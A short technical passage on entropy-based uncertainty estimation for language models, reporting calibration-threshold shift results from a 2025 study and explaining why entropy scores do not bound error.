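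To reject answers by their entropy, the user needs a threshold. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 methods on two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used calibration questions to set each threshold to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share actually caught differed from the chosen one. For Kernel Language Entropy with Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, the average difference was 4.7 percentage points when the calibration questions came from the same data set and 17.3 points when they were mathematics problems. Semantic entropy was less sensitive to this change, with differences of 3.5 and 7.3 points.

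None of these entropies bounds the error, because the kernel compares the model's answers with one another, not with the correct answer. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in every sample, the entropy is zero. Conformal prediction could turn such a score into a guarantee about the average error rate, but only for questions exchangeable with the calibration questions.
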